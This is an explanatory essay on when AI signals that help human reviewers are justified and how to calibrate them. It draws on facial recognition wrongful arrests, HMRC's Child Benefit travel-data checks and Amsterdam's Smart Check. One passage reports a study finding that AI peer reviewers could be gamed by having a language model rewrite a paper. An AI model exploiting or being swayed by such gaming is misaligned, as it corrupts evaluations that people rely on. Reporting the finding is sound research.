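# When an AI system should withhold a warning from human reviewers, and how to grade the evidence behind the warnings it gives

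## What a review-support signal is and how it can mislead

Many organisations use AI systems to help people check cases. A welfare agency's software scores benefit claims for possible ineligibility, a hospital's software marks scans that may show a tumour, and police use software to search a photo collection for a face. Each system produces a *signal*, an output that gives a human *reviewer* information about a case but leaves the decision to them. For example, a caseworker opens a flagged claim and either pays it or asks for more documents. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide when the data are good enough to justify a signal, and how the reviewer will know how far to rely on it.

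An automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without anyone's judgement, as when a bank's software blocks a card payment. In practice, the difference depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a fraud flag freezes a claimant's money until a caseworker clears it, and the caseworker has a six-week backlog, the flag works as a decision for those six weeks, even if it is officially a review-support signal. Much the same is true when reviewers are allowed to disagree with a flag but lack the time or information to do so.

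### Three outputs that often look like two

A system that checks a case can end with "concern found", "no concern found", or "no signal can be given". The last applies when, for example, a record is missing or an image is too dark. Home Covid-19 tests also distinguish these three outcomes. Two lines mean a positive result, and a control line alone means a negative one. If the control line does not appear, the test has not worked, and the user has learned nothing about the infection.

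Many AI systems don't distinguish cases the model found ordinary from cases it could not assess. Typically, the model computes a score for every case, and the software shows a flag if the score passes a threshold and a blank otherwise. A blank can therefore mean that the model examined a claim and found it ordinary, or that the claim's income records never loaded. A busy caseworker will take both as an all-clear. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and treat "could not assess" as a mild accusation. Maria Lungu and Steven L. Johnson, University of Virginia researchers who study police use of AI, observe in Salon that a model's output does not usually indicate uncertainty unless someone builds that in.

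*Abstention* means that the system declines to give a signal on a case and says so, for example by marking a claim "not assessed, scan illegible". A *deferral* is an abstention that passes the case to a person for an unaided decision, so the caseworker gets the illegible claim with no score and works from the paper. Some abstentions are not deferrals, since the agency could instead ask the claimant for a clearer copy and run the model again.

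### One model, 100,000 claims

A fairly good model can produce mostly wrong flags. In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are ineligible. Its model catches 80% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 5% of the eligible ones.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

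The 4,900 are *false positives*, flagged cases that don't have the problem being checked for. The 400 are *false negatives*, cases that have the problem but weren't flagged. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the problem, is 2%. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that have the problem, is 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25%, so a caseworker should expect to find nothing wrong in about three out of four flagged claims.

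The reason is that the eligible claims outnumber the ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them still yields a large pile. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of ineligible claims that the model catches and *f* for the share of eligible claims that it wrongly flags:

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose the agency uses the same model on a group of claims in which 10% are ineligible. The model flags 8,000 of the 10,000 ineligible claims and 4,500 of the 90,000 eligible ones, so its positive predictive value rises to 64%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would fall below 2%.

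A flag from this model is 16 times as likely on an ineligible claim as on an eligible one (80% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of ineligibility by 16, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 49 become 16 to 49, and odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9. A vendor can measure this factor in advance, though it may change when the claims differ from those in the vendor's test. The starting odds depend on where the agency uses the model, so a vendor's brochure cannot supply them.

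Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the model is right on 94.7% of claims, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 98%. The phrase "false positive rate" is also ambiguous, because people use it both for the share of innocent cases that get flagged (5% in the example) and for the share of flags that are wrong (75%). The difference could matter in Reno, Nevada, where Jason Killinger is suing the city over his arrest, which followed a casino's face recognition alert. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director put the system's false positive rate at around 10%, while a former guard swore that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were wrong. The guard was plainly counting wrong alerts as a share of all alerts, so both could be right if the director was counting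 something else.

Lowering the threshold catches more ineligible claims but also flags more eligible ones, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The agency can also have the system abstain on some claims. The model in the example makes 5,300 errors in all, counting both kinds. Suppose that 2,600 of them fall among 10,000 claims with poor paperwork, and that the system abstains on those claims. *Coverage*, the share of cases on which the system does not abstain, drops to 90%. *Selective risk*, the error rate on the cases where it does not abstain, drops from 5.3% to 3% (2,700 errors in 90,000 claims). Whether this is an improvement overall depends on who handles the other 10,000 claims and how many mistakes they make.

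### What a score leaves out

A score on a screen may or may not be a probability. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A calibrated display for the claims model would show about 25% beside a typical flag. Face recognition software usually reports a similarity score instead. In a brief in the Reno case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project argued that such a score measures how alike two faces appear, not the probability that they belong to one person. Biometric Update agrees on that point, though it disputes other parts of the brief. The former guard said he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. This is one side's testimony in an ongoing lawsuit, but a perfect score can be given to the wrong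 person because two strangers can look very alike.

Even a well-calibrated probability does not show how good the evidence behind it is. An *evidence grade* rates that evidence separately from the probability that the signal is right. Suppose two claims each have a 30% chance of ineligibility. The first figure comes from payroll records matched by tax number and from thousands of similar past claims. The second comes from a surname and a hand-typed address that resemble those of somebody with undeclared income. The two claims should get very different grades, and a sensible caseworker would handle them differently, because one phone call could double the second figure or bring it close to zero.

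The second claim rests on *weak data*, meaning data that are sparse, incomplete, error-prone or only indirectly related to the question. Weak data differ from *contestable data*, whose meaning or labels informed people can reasonably dispute. Suppose the agency trained its model on past rulings about whether two adults at one address form a single household. If experienced caseworkers disagree about half of those rulings, adding more records of the same kind will not settle what the model should have learned.

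### How a lead became a conclusion

In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a series of bank frauds in which cameras had filmed a woman using a fake identity card. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case and ran the photo from a fake card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos scraped from the internet. The tool returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential lead, according to a later legal complaint summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). West Fargo passed the result on to Fargo. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos.

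The search therefore looked for people whose faces resembled the photo on the card, but the detectives used it to identify who had stood at the bank counter. Zibolski himself pointed out that the photo on a fake card might not show the person carrying it. This gap matters more than any error rate, because if a fraudster had put Lipps's own picture on the card, even a flawless matching program would have led police to the same innocent woman.

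A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee two weeks later. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (Sottile, CNN) reports that she spent more than three months in jail there before her transfer to North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee when the frauds took place. The charges were dropped, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after more than five months. The match may not account for all of that time, because the complaint also mentions alleged probation violations in Tennessee, tied to unrelated earlier conduct, which the authorities there resolved before her extradition.

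Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, in September 2026. The city and Heck deny that he presented the match as a positive identification, and they say investigators also used other methods. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that they acknowledge the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in early December that the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

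After the charges were dismissed, the prosecutor could still file them again. One of Lipps's lawyers told Ratanpal (2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*) that the authorities had never formally retracted their suspicion of her. They had withdrawn "concern found" but had not replaced it with "no concern found".

### Why a reviewer does not make a weak signal safe

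People were involved at every step of the Lipps case, but people can show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. A caseworker shows it by rejecting a sound claim because of a flag, and also by approving a bad claim because no flag appeared. How strong the tendency is under different screen designs is a question for experiments. In Reno, Killinger was carrying a driver's licence that identified him as someone other than the person the casino had barred. The licence should have discredited the match, but the arresting officer, according to Biometric Update, instead raised the possibility that an employee at the licensing office had conspired to supply it. A detective later watched footage of the barred person and saw that the two were different people.

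Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that a Fargo detective did check the result. He compared Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect and concluded from her features, build and hair that she was the same woman. The complaint says Lipps did not look like the suspect. But face search software selects people because they look like the photo, so a reviewer who checks whether the candidate looks like the photo is repeating the software's test. Suppose that a database holds 100 million people and the software wrongly matches one in 10 million. Each search will return about ten strangers who closely resemble the photo, plus the right person if they are in the database.

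A useful check adds evidence that the model has not already used. In the claims example, the odds that a flagged claim is ineligible are 16 to 49, or about 25%. Suppose a caseworker then finds evidence from a source the model had not seen, such as an employer's reply to a letter, and that evidence is 16 times as likely for an ineligible claim as for an eligible one. The odds become 256 to 49, and the probability rises to about 84%. If she only rereads the form the model has already scored, the odds barely change, so the probability is still about 25% even though the file now records a human review.

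Adding reviewers does not help if each relies on the one before. A detective, a judge and the arresting officers could all have acted on the same unverified resemblance, each more confident because the last had approved it. Reviewers also have reason to skim when there are many flags and most are false. At 20 minutes each, the 6,500 flags in the example would take over 2,100 hours to review, with three quarters of that time spent on people who had done nothing wrong.

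Printed warnings seem to do little on their own. Clearview requires police to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive", and Tom's Hardware cites an ACLU submission which found that in at least five of seven wrongful arrests, police had received explicit warnings that a match is not probable cause. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen known wrongful arrests in the United States, but a list of wrongful arrests includes only the cases that went wrong, so it can't show how many matches were correct or how many bad ones reviewers rejected.

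Some reviewers do decline to act on a match. West Fargo's police had the same match and charged nobody because they judged that they lacked the evidence. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, told A&E that police should treat a match like an anonymous tip. He said that in the Lipps case, police had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA to check the match against.

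## Deciding whether the data can support a signal

According to Wessler, police could have checked the Lipps match against fingerprints and DNA. Whether such an independent check exists is one of five things to find out before training or tuning a model. The others are whether the records measure the thing of interest or only a stand-in for it, who is missing from them, whether an innocent explanation could produce the same record, and whether qualified people agree on the labels. Builders use labels, the answers attached to past cases (such as "ineligible"), to train and score the model. If the answer to any of the five is bad enough, the data can't support a signal, however good the model is.

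### Stand-ins and missing people

Developers rarely have records of exactly what they want to detect. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but nobody records every crime, so developers train on arrests. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call what developers want to predict the construct and the recorded substitute the target. A model can predict its target very well and still be wrong about the construct. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, they will arrest people there more often for the same behaviour, and a model trained on arrests will score those people as more dangerous.

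A stand-in that sounds sensible can still differ widely from what it is meant to measure. ImpactPro, a program that selects patients for extra medical help, used healthcare costs to stand for medical need. Wang and colleagues point out that costs are often a poor guide to need, because people who struggle to get care have low costs however ill they are.

One way to test a stand-in is to describe a case where it would differ from the construct, then check a few hundred past cases by hand to see how often that happens. In a benefits agency, for example, the label "payment stopped" differs from "claimant ineligible" whenever an eligible person loses payment for not answering a letter.

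People missing from the data are harder to spot, because nothing in the data shows that they are missing. Upstart, a lending company, knows who defaulted only among the people who got a loan. Wang and colleagues also describe a hospital model that linked asthma with a lower risk of readmission. Hospitals had tended to send asthma patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk, so the records could not show how those patients would fare without that care. More records from the same source would not have helped. A random sample can fill some of these gaps if the organisation checks everyone in it, not just the people who already look suspicious.

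### A flight out and no flight back

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, claimants must live in the UK. But a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. In 2024 HMRC began a pilot that compared claimants' names with travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examined what followed in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

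This was data matching without a learned model. The Home Office used a fixed rule to flag claimants whom its data showed as out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff then opened the enquiries. The five questions still apply, and the case is easier to follow because no model's workings obscure the faults in the records.

The travel data came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so it recorded an intention to travel. Someone who booked a trip, fell ill and stayed at home could appear to have left and never returned. The pilot used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear to have stayed there. The same could happen to people in Northern Ireland who flew out, returned through Ireland and drove home across the land border. The UK does not currently collect border control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing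 systems did not hold its data on arrivals.

The value of such a record as evidence of emigration depends on how often emigrants produce it compared with people who still live in the UK. The same ratio was 16 for the invented claims model. It must have been much lower for Northern Ireland than elsewhere, because residents could produce the record in everyday life. In a letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants who faced an enquiry in the later rollout (90%) were eligible, compared with roughly 60% of the other claimants. When HMRC excluded Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland, it found that the rest were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK. The higher error rate in Northern Ireland therefore came from travel to Ireland, which an average error rate would have hidden.

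### The payroll check

HMRC knew about many of these limits. In the pilot, experienced staff looked up each matched claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages to HMRC. If a claimant had ongoing UK employment during or after the supposed absence, HMRC opened no enquiry and kept paying. The check removed 12% of the pilot's matches.

The payroll check worked as corroboration because payroll records and flight bookings are rarely wrong for the same reason. A cancelled holiday, for example, leaves a false trace in the airline's data but doesn't affect the employer's. But the check could only clear people. Self-employed claimants and parents without a job do not appear in PAYE, so a missing record was not evidence that somebody had emigrated. Even a payroll entry took judgement to interpret, since it might be a pension or come from an international employer.

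HMRC began the first full rollout in August 2025 with temporary staff, because the experienced compliance staff it had planned to use were not available in time. At a workshop, without a formal risk assessment, HMRC staff decided that the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Meanwhile, the period covered by the travel data had grown from 12 months to five years, which nobody had planned. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched had stayed about the same. A steady rate of flags is therefore no evidence that the flags still mean the same thing. Because of the longer period, some families faced questions about absences that had ended before their child was born.

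HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. The National Audit Office compared the results, as of April 2026, with those of the pilot:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
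| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing payroll check can't explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to a later decision to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the auditor thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also says that the payroll check it eventually brought back was less robust than the pilot's and favoured the claimant. The five-year window may have contributed too. Some of the fall could therefore come from more lenient labels rather than worse matches.

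HMRC did not check payroll records before opening enquiries, and 5,327 claimants lost payments that this check could have protected. Another 8,829 were eligible but had no payroll record that cleared them. Running the check first would have prevented over a third of the wrongful suspensions, but about 48% of the remaining suspensions would still have affected eligible families. To avoid most of the other wrongful suspensions, HMRC would have had to ask claimants before stopping their payments.

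The count of families labelled "ineligible" may include eligible families who never answered, because HMRC ended payments for people who did not reply. Replying was hard work, especially for anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area, because their form ran to 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot.

### Why 71% became 59%

At one point HMRC told MPs that the share of claimants whose payments it had wrongly suspended was 71%. The auditor's figure is 59%. The gap probably arose because HMRC settled the eligible cases first. Payroll checks and phone calls cleared many people within weeks. HMRC usually had to wait for evidence or for a deadline to pass before it could find someone ineligible, and it had given claimants four extra weeks to respond.

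The monthly counts in Marks's letter show the effect. At the end of December, 12,800 of the 13,800 closed cases were eligible, or 93%. The eligible share fell to 72% by the end of January and 59% by the end of February. A figure of 71% fits a count of closed cases from around the end of January. The auditor instead divided by all 23,794 enquiries in April, when nearly all had closed. The eligible share then rose slowly as claimants challenged decisions and supplied more evidence. By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, so 39% of closed cases were ineligible.

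The National Audit Office's press summary gives a third figure, "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments without warning. This figure appears to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared later.

The same timing problem affects the figures for the repaired process. HMRC restarted in March 2026, with the payroll check as the first step again and ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys added to the flight data. It now removes cases where the child was born after the absence, and it gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed so far were ineligible. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100 new enquiries, and if eligible cases close first again, the final share of ineligible cases will be higher.

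HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had assumed £128 million for the year, based on completing more enquiries than it did. The £60 million is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, more than four years of payments for one child, so the estimate probably depends on how long HMRC would otherwise have kept paying. HMRC had projected from the pilot that it would save £366 million over five years, with a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects savings to fall short of the roughly £350 million in the government's 2024 budget documents. HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference, this time with a safeguard against absences that predate the claim.

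These sums exclude the time eligible families spent finding bank statements and old tickets. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout and, by April 2026, had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC says complaints stayed low, but its performance measures tracked compliance and gave little evidence of what claimants went through.

### When experts dispute the labels

Contestable data may have no agreed answer, unlike the question of whether a family lives in the UK, which usually has one even if HMRC had trouble finding it. A team can easily check for this problem by having two qualified people label the same cases independently. If they disagree on 30% of the cases, a yes-or-no model can match only one of them on each of those cases, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%, no matter how much data it has.

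In scientific peer review, for example, developers now offer AI tools that flag weak papers for human reviewers. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, examined 23 recent papers that link machine-detectable features to research quality. She separates integrity checks from what she calls epistemic filtering. An integrity check tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance whether the cited works exist and whether the authors' code reproduces their numbers. Epistemic filtering uses signs such as replication to judge how valuable or believable the science is, and specialists in research methods disagree about what those signs show.

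Replication, which means repeating a study on new data, can miss a true effect if the repeat study is too small. It can also confirm a false effect every time. In machine learning, for example, a method may beat its rivals again and again because the test questions leaked into its training data. Another proposed sign of a true effect is robustness across a "multiverse", in which software reruns an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices, such as which variables to control for. A result that holds in 80% of the runs is not necessarily 80% likely to be true, because the runs are not a random sample. Somebody chose which analyses to include, and another expert would have chosen others.

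Hullman also uses a model that other researchers had fitted to psychology studies to estimate how much a reviewer gains from knowing whether a result was statistically significant or whether an exact replication succeeded. Both facts help the reviewer judge whether the effect is large compared with the noise in the study, but neither improves on what the reviewer would already have assumed about whether the effect runs in the reported direction. The example covers only one body of research, but it shows that how informative a signal is depends on what the reviewer is trying to decide.

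Hullman wants developers to write down what they hope to learn from a signal, what decision it should inform, and what must be true for that knowledge to bear on the decision. They should also list cases where the signal fails, ways reviewers might misread it, and how authors will change their behaviour once they know about it. She disagrees with the common view that a human reviewer can decide how much weight to give each flag, because if the developers can't say how to use a flag, an average reviewer is unlikely to work it out.

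Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, arguing that today's AI systems should not write peer reviews. They found that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, and that having a language model rewrite a paper could raise its score significantly. Their remedy is to wait for a system that authors can't game, which Hullman thinks will never exist. Their finding about agreement also matters outside peer review. If a team uses several AI models to label its data, high agreement among them may show only that the models share tendencies.

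Hullman's distinction also suggests making the signal narrower when experts can't agree. A reviewer can check in a minute whether "this reference does not exist" is true, but "this paper is weak" may start an argument. A benefits agency whose caseworkers disagree about what counts as a single household could flag that two claimants share an address and let the caseworkers decide whether they form one household.

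### Whether to predict at all

Wang and colleagues argue that systems that predict a person's future should have to meet a much higher standard than systems that detect a fact someone could already check. A caseworker can, with effort, find out whether a claimant has moved abroad, but nobody can yet check whether a defendant will miss a court date next spring. They use "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts a future outcome for an individual and so drives a decision about that person. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, then studied eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection. They raise seven objections and report at least partial evidence for each one in all eight cases.

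Some of the objections concern stand-in labels and unrepresentative data. Another is that an accurate prediction may not help anyone. Software may correctly rate a student as very likely to drop out, but extra tutoring will not keep her if she is leaving because she is moving to another city. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as when a court sets higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score and the higher bail makes reoffending more likely.

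They also doubt that anyone can predict individual lives well. They cite a study in which COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Prediction tools have disappointed in medicine too. The software company Epic said its sepsis warning tool had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A later independent study found an AUC of 0.63 for the tool.

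The 2023 draft calls such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning developers must show that a tool avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. The journal version argues instead that the practice fails on its own terms. Neither version amounts to a ban. Wang and colleagues accept that the stakes matter, and they object little to a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday. They also say their argument weakens as a system moves away from their definition, for example when a person treats the score as one factor among several.

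One reply is that somebody will make the decision anyway. Judges and caseworkers are inconsistent, expensive and biased, and they rarely have to state what they are trying to achieve. Wang and colleagues make this argument themselves, and their evidence on COMPAS gives it some support. The program only matched untrained people, but it has not been shown to do worse than a judge. Withdrawing the software would leave the human errors in place and make them harder to measure.

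The reply is strong when the choice is between a person's prediction and a machine's. But if an outcome is close to unpredictable, people can't predict it either, and the institution might do better to stop relying on predictions. A court could help defendants turn up for hearings instead of predicting who won't. A college could hold a lottery among qualified applicants, and an agency could use published categories or check claims at random. So a fair test compares the proposed signal both with unaided staff and with a simple rule or a random draw. Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate where every alternative would cause other serious harms.

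### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to meet this burden of proof. Its Smart Check model used 15 data points to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The model falls slightly outside the definition of predictive optimization because it assessed the current application, not the applicant's future, but the objections about labels, missing data and unequal treatment still apply. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register (algoritmes.overheid.nl), the developers trained the model on historical data. If the labels came from earlier investigations, they covered only the people staff had chosen to investigate.

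In the same entry, the city turned the argument from human fallibility into claims that a trial could test. It said that the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation, and that it treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age and nationality. Not everyone thought this was the right test. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had been advising the city informally, was astonished to hear that it planned to run every welfare application through an algorithm.

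The city ran a pilot from April to August 2023, and accounts of the result differ. According to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the evaluators could not determine whether it discriminated. Journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. Guo and Geiger (2025) treat the project as a failure in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. According to a Rainforest Journalism Fund summary of the investigation, the city had already revised the model once after finding bias in tests, and scrapped it because some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women.

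The accounts can both be right about fairness, because a model can make fewer wrong flags overall and still wrongly flag too many women. They are harder to reconcile on effectiveness, because the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city itself found the system "still not fair and effective", while an evaluation rated it above the old method.

A short pilot can easily produce an inconclusive finding on bias. Suppose a model wrongly flags 25 of 500 eligible men and 35 of 500 eligible women. The women's rate is 40% higher, which would be serious if it persisted. But even if the model treated both groups identically, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in roughly one pilot in five. A city that wants a firmer answer needs more cases, and it can get them only by exposing more people to a system that may be unfair.

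Smart Check partly supports each side of the argument. Wang and colleagues would say that a developer who can't rule out discrimination has not met the burden of proof, and Amsterdam in effect agreed when it scrapped the model. That decision avoided adding a new source of bias but left the old one in place. The city's own analysis had rated existing practice as less equal than the model on almost every characteristic, and nothing in the pilot showed that unaided staff were fairer.

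### A checklist that can end in "build no signal"

A team should answer these questions before it trains a model, and again whenever a data source, time window or upfront check changes. Satisfactory answers only mean that a signal is worth attempting. The evidence in each case still needs a formal grade, and people still need a way to challenge the result.

1. What does the team want to detect, what does the record actually contain, and how often do the two differ in a sample checked by hand? If nobody can establish the truth even for a sample, build no signal.
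2. Who is missing from the records, or appears only because someone already suspected them? Collect a random sample that includes the missing people, or keep the system away from them.
3. What innocent events would leave the same record, and how common are they in each region or group? Where innocent people produce the record about as often as anyone else, build no signal.
4. Which independent source could contradict the record, whom does it leave out, and will the staff who are really available be able to use it? If there is no such source, the most that a signal should trigger is a question to the person concerned. If reviewers have no time to ask, build no signal.
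5. Do qualified people agree when they label the same cases separately? If they don't, narrow the signal to a fact on which they do agree. If no such fact would be useful, build no signal.
6. What will a reviewer do differently because of the signal, and is there evidence that doing it helps? If the action would be the same either way, build no signal.
7. Does the signal beat unaided staff, a simple written rule and a random draw on the same cases, once the team has counted the harm to people it wrongly flags? If it does not, or if a pilot large enough to tell would itself do too much harm, build no signal.

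## Estimating the probability that a signal is right

Even when the data support a signal, reviewers need to know how often similar signals are right. Among claims that score 0.65, the share that are ineligible could be 65%, 25% or 90%, because ordinary training does not guarantee that scores match frequencies. The same is true of percentages that a language model writes in its answers, so both kinds of number have to be checked against actual outcomes.

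### From a score to a percentage

Suppose the benefits agency keeps 10,000 past claims out of training and establishes whether each was eligible. It runs the model on these claims and groups them by score. If 400 claims scored between 0.6 and 0.7, and 100 of those were ineligible, reviewers should be shown a probability of about 25% that a claim scoring 0.65 is ineligible. Repeating this for every band of scores gives a conversion table, which is the simplest form of recalibration. The agency then has to check the table on a fresh set of claims, because the table will match the claims used to build it even if it is inaccurate for others.

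Narrow bands hold few cases, so developers usually fit a formula instead. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every prediction by one constant. If the constant is 2, the odds become their own square root, so 99 to 1 (99%) becomes about 10 to 1 (91%). Platt scaling can also raise or lower all the predictions together. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. None of these methods puts a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one, so they don't make a model better at separating eligible claims from ineligible ones.

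The last step is to repeat the check within subgroups. Suppose the agency splits the 6,500 flags from the earlier example by type of work:

| Flagged claims | Number | Average stated probability | Found ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,500 | 25% | 1,500 (27%) |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 25% | 100 (10%) |
| All | 6,500 | 25% | 1,600 (25%) |

The overall figure is right, but the display overstates the risk for self-employed claimants two and a half times.

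A model's average prediction can also be close to the true rate when its predictions for low-risk and high-risk cases are wrong. *Hemoptysis risk in hospitalized patients with bronchiectasis* reports a test of a model that predicts which patients with a chronic lung disease will cough up blood. The researchers divided new patients into thirds by predicted risk. In the lowest third, the model predicted 21.4% on average, but only 2.9% of patients coughed up blood. In the middle third the figures were 35.7% and 34.3%, and in the highest they were 51.0% and 65.7%. Across all three groups, the model predicted 36% on average and the true rate was 34%.

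Developers often sum up calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bands by stated probability, take the gap between the stated and observed rates in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. An ECE of 0.05 means the stated and observed rates differ by about five percentage points on average. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result depends on how the bands are drawn and is sensitive to small test sets.

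A useless model can also have a low ECE. A program that gave every claim a 2% chance of being ineligible would have an ECE of zero. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ineligible, 0 for eligible). Lower is better. The 2% program would score 0.020, and the claims model, which gives flagged claims 25% and the rest 0.4%, would score 0.016.

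### Seven right out of ten

The agency can correct its figure for self-employed claimants only if it has checked enough of them. If it has checked ten flags of some kind and seven were right, its best estimate is 70%, the same as if 700 out of 1,000 had been right. But the 95% interval, a range built so that it captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples, runs from about 40% to 89% for the ten flags and from 67% to 73% for the thousand. These figures use Wilson's method; the more conservative Clopper–Pearson method gives roughly 35% to 93% for the ten. Both intervals assume that the checked flags are a random sample of the ones reviewers will see, so a thousand checks at one office may be a poor guide to the rate at another.

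This example contains two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing enough, and more data of the same kind reduces it, as the extra 990 flags did here. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is what remains when the model has learned all it can from its inputs. Even if the agency knew that the true rate was exactly 70%, it couldn't tell from the score alone whether the next flag was right. More flags wouldn't help with this, but a different kind of evidence might, such as a letter from the claimant's employer. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore "irreducible" only with the present inputs.

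Small samples also make it hard to choose between models. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical imaging models. For one type of model that classified breast ultrasounds, the best version misclassified 9.6% of the 156 test images. Under their Clopper–Pearson comparison, another version had to misclassify nearly 22% to count as worse. That comparison is conservative, and a test that compared the models image by image did distinguish more of them. Still, if a hospital chooses the model with the fewest errors on 156 images, that model's lead may be mostly luck.

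### When the population changes

A conversion from scores to percentages holds only for the population it came from. When the population changes, a different base rate is the easiest problem to correct. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The aneurysm rate was 2.4% among patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. This difference made the predictions poorly calibrated, so the researchers shifted them all by the same amount on the log-odds scale. If only the base rate differs, moving from the lower rate to the higher one multiplies every patient's odds by about 4.4, so a 10% risk becomes about 33%.

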